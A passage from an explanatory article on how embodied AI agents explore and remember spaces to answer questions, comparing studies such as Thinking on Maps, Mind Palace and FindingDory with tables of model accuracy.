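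Other results from the same study support the critics. The agents' memories held less accurate information about where they had been on detours than about the rest of the route, so having a goal did affect what they remembered. The second agent travelled only between the two places the first one had connected, never to a third. Wijmans and colleagues also examined agents with depth cameras and found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be recovered from their memories. They suspect that agents build maps only when easier solutions aren't available. EQA agents have cameras, so the findings about sightless agents may not apply to them.

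The researchers trained one variant of the agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, and it memorised the shortest paths. It reached every target in that house but none in new houses. Agents with the same kind of goal did well in new houses after training in many, so the failure came from the lack of variety in training.

### One map, three routes

*Thinking on Maps* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared exploration strategies using pretrained language models. It represented small areas of 15 cities as 20-by-20 grids, with roads and 9 to 21 places of interest. Each model received text descriptions of the squares around its position, then answered 24 multiple-choice questions per city about directions, distances, nearby places, dense areas and shortest routes.

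A program chose the destinations, going to the nearest place it had explored least, to a random place in view, or through a fixed list of errands between pairs of places, however far apart. Wei and colleagues call the list of errands task-driven. In all three cases, the questions came only after the exploration. The last column shows the effect of keeping the nearest-place route but replacing the model's raw record of the trip with one that lists each place and route once, in the order of travel.

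| Model | Nearest place | Random place | Errands | Nearest place, tidier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 67.2% | 71.4% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 61.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.9% | 45.8% | 44.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.6% | 47.5% | 48.1% | 55.8% |

The researchers conclude that the exploration strategy had a limited effect on accuracy. That is true of Gemini and GPT-5.2, but the scores of Claude and Qwen-3 each varied by eight or nine points and were lowest after the errands. With 360 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance alone. DeepSeek, however, did best after the errands. Claude's results also differed by question type. After the errands it was much worse at directions than after random exploration (63% against 84%) but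 somewhat better at distances (78% against 73%).

Every strategy in the experiment continued until the agent had visited every place on the map, whereas an EQA agent stops when it has its answer. The study therefore tests whether the order of visits matters, but not what happens when an agent leaves part of the map unexplored, which is what critics of goal-directed exploration worry about most. The models also didn't choose their own routes.

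Memory had a larger effect on most of the models. GPT-5.2 gained 34 points from a tidier record of the same walk. The record's format also affected which questions the model could answer. With a graph of places and the roads between them, GPT-5.2 got 92% of the route questions right but only 32% of the direction questions. With the tidy list, it got 92% and 75%. A record can therefore be inadequate for some kinds of question even when the exploration behind it was complete.

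### Many questions in one building

If an EQA agent keeps its memory from one question to the next, goal-directed searches can add up to a general map. Suppose each search shows the agent 30% of a house, independently of the other searches. The unseen share then shrinks by a factor of 0.7 each time, to 17% after five searches and 3% after ten. But real questions are related, so if an owner asks mostly about the kitchen, the robot will know little about the bedrooms, however long it remembers.

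The agent also has to remember observations that weren't useful when it made them. The sightless agents, which remembered detours poorly, and the plain explorer, which visited every object but could describe none, show how this can fail. One remedy is to store observations independently of the question, as ObsGraph does.

Ginting and colleagues tested agents that combine old records with new searches. Their benchmark has 150 questions about three simulated places and two real ones. The simulated places change from day to day, and the real ones, an office and an industrial site, come with 11 recordings made over six months. Some questions are about the past, some are about the present, and some require information about both, such as "Are we missing anything we usually have for breakfast?"

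Mind Palace keeps a separate scene graph of areas, viewpoints and objects for each past run. When a question arrives, a language model chooses what to look for and which past runs to check. The system usually looks through old images first, since recalling them requires no walking, and uses what it finds to choose where to search now. It stops recalling when more memories wouldn't change its next move. For example, if it already predicts that the object is on the second floor, it goes upstairs without recalling more.

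All the systems in the table use GPT-4o. Correctness is scored from 0 to 100, and efficiency is the path score weighted by correctness, out of 1.

| System | Correctness | Efficiency | Past images used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind Palace | 65.0 | 0.45 | 23 |
| Mind Palace, with early stopping of recall | 61.8 | 0.42 | 16 |
| Model with past images, unable to move | 52.9 | – | 100 |
| Model with past images, able to move | 43.7 | 0.29 | 100 |
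| Model with text descriptions of past images, unable to move | 44.3 | – | 0 |
| Model with text descriptions of past images, able to move | 36.8 | 0.19 | 0 |

The simpler systems scored lower when they could explore than when limited to their records, by nine points with images and by seven or eight with text. With only 150 questions, each gap could be partly due to chance, but all of them are in the same direction. Lasting memory doesn't help much if the agent can't find the relevant part of it. Mind Palace scored 12 points higher than the model given 100 images at once, while using fewer than a quarter as many.

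The researchers also ran the system on a legged robot in an office of 1,000 square metres with 27 areas, using records of ten earlier inspections. Over seven questions, the robot made an average of three to ten fewer room searches than a robot without memory.

Those inspections were general tours rather than searches made to answer earlier questions. The trial therefore supports combining general exploration with a goal-directed search, but it doesn't show that goal-directed searches alone would build a good enough record.

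*FindingDory* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that comes closer to testing that question. An agent with full knowledge of a simulated home first carries out randomly chosen tasks that involve moving around and handling objects. The agent under test then enters the same home and uses a log of what happened to find places or fetch things. The log was recorded in pursuit of other goals, as a robot's memories of its errands would be. But the first agent knows the home in advance, so its log contains none of the wrong turns and half-finished searches that a real robot would accumulate.

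Guo and colleagues' SuperNav-1.5 did its own searching and kept its notes, but its second search was for the same object, so its small gain is weak evidence of how useful the notes would be for a different goal.

Even a complete tour misses what happens when the robot isn't looking. In the office, someone asked for a desk that nobody had used in recent days. The robot chose one that was in use because it had looked empty during the one hour a day when the robot walked past. No way of exploring in that hour could have shown who sat there at other times.
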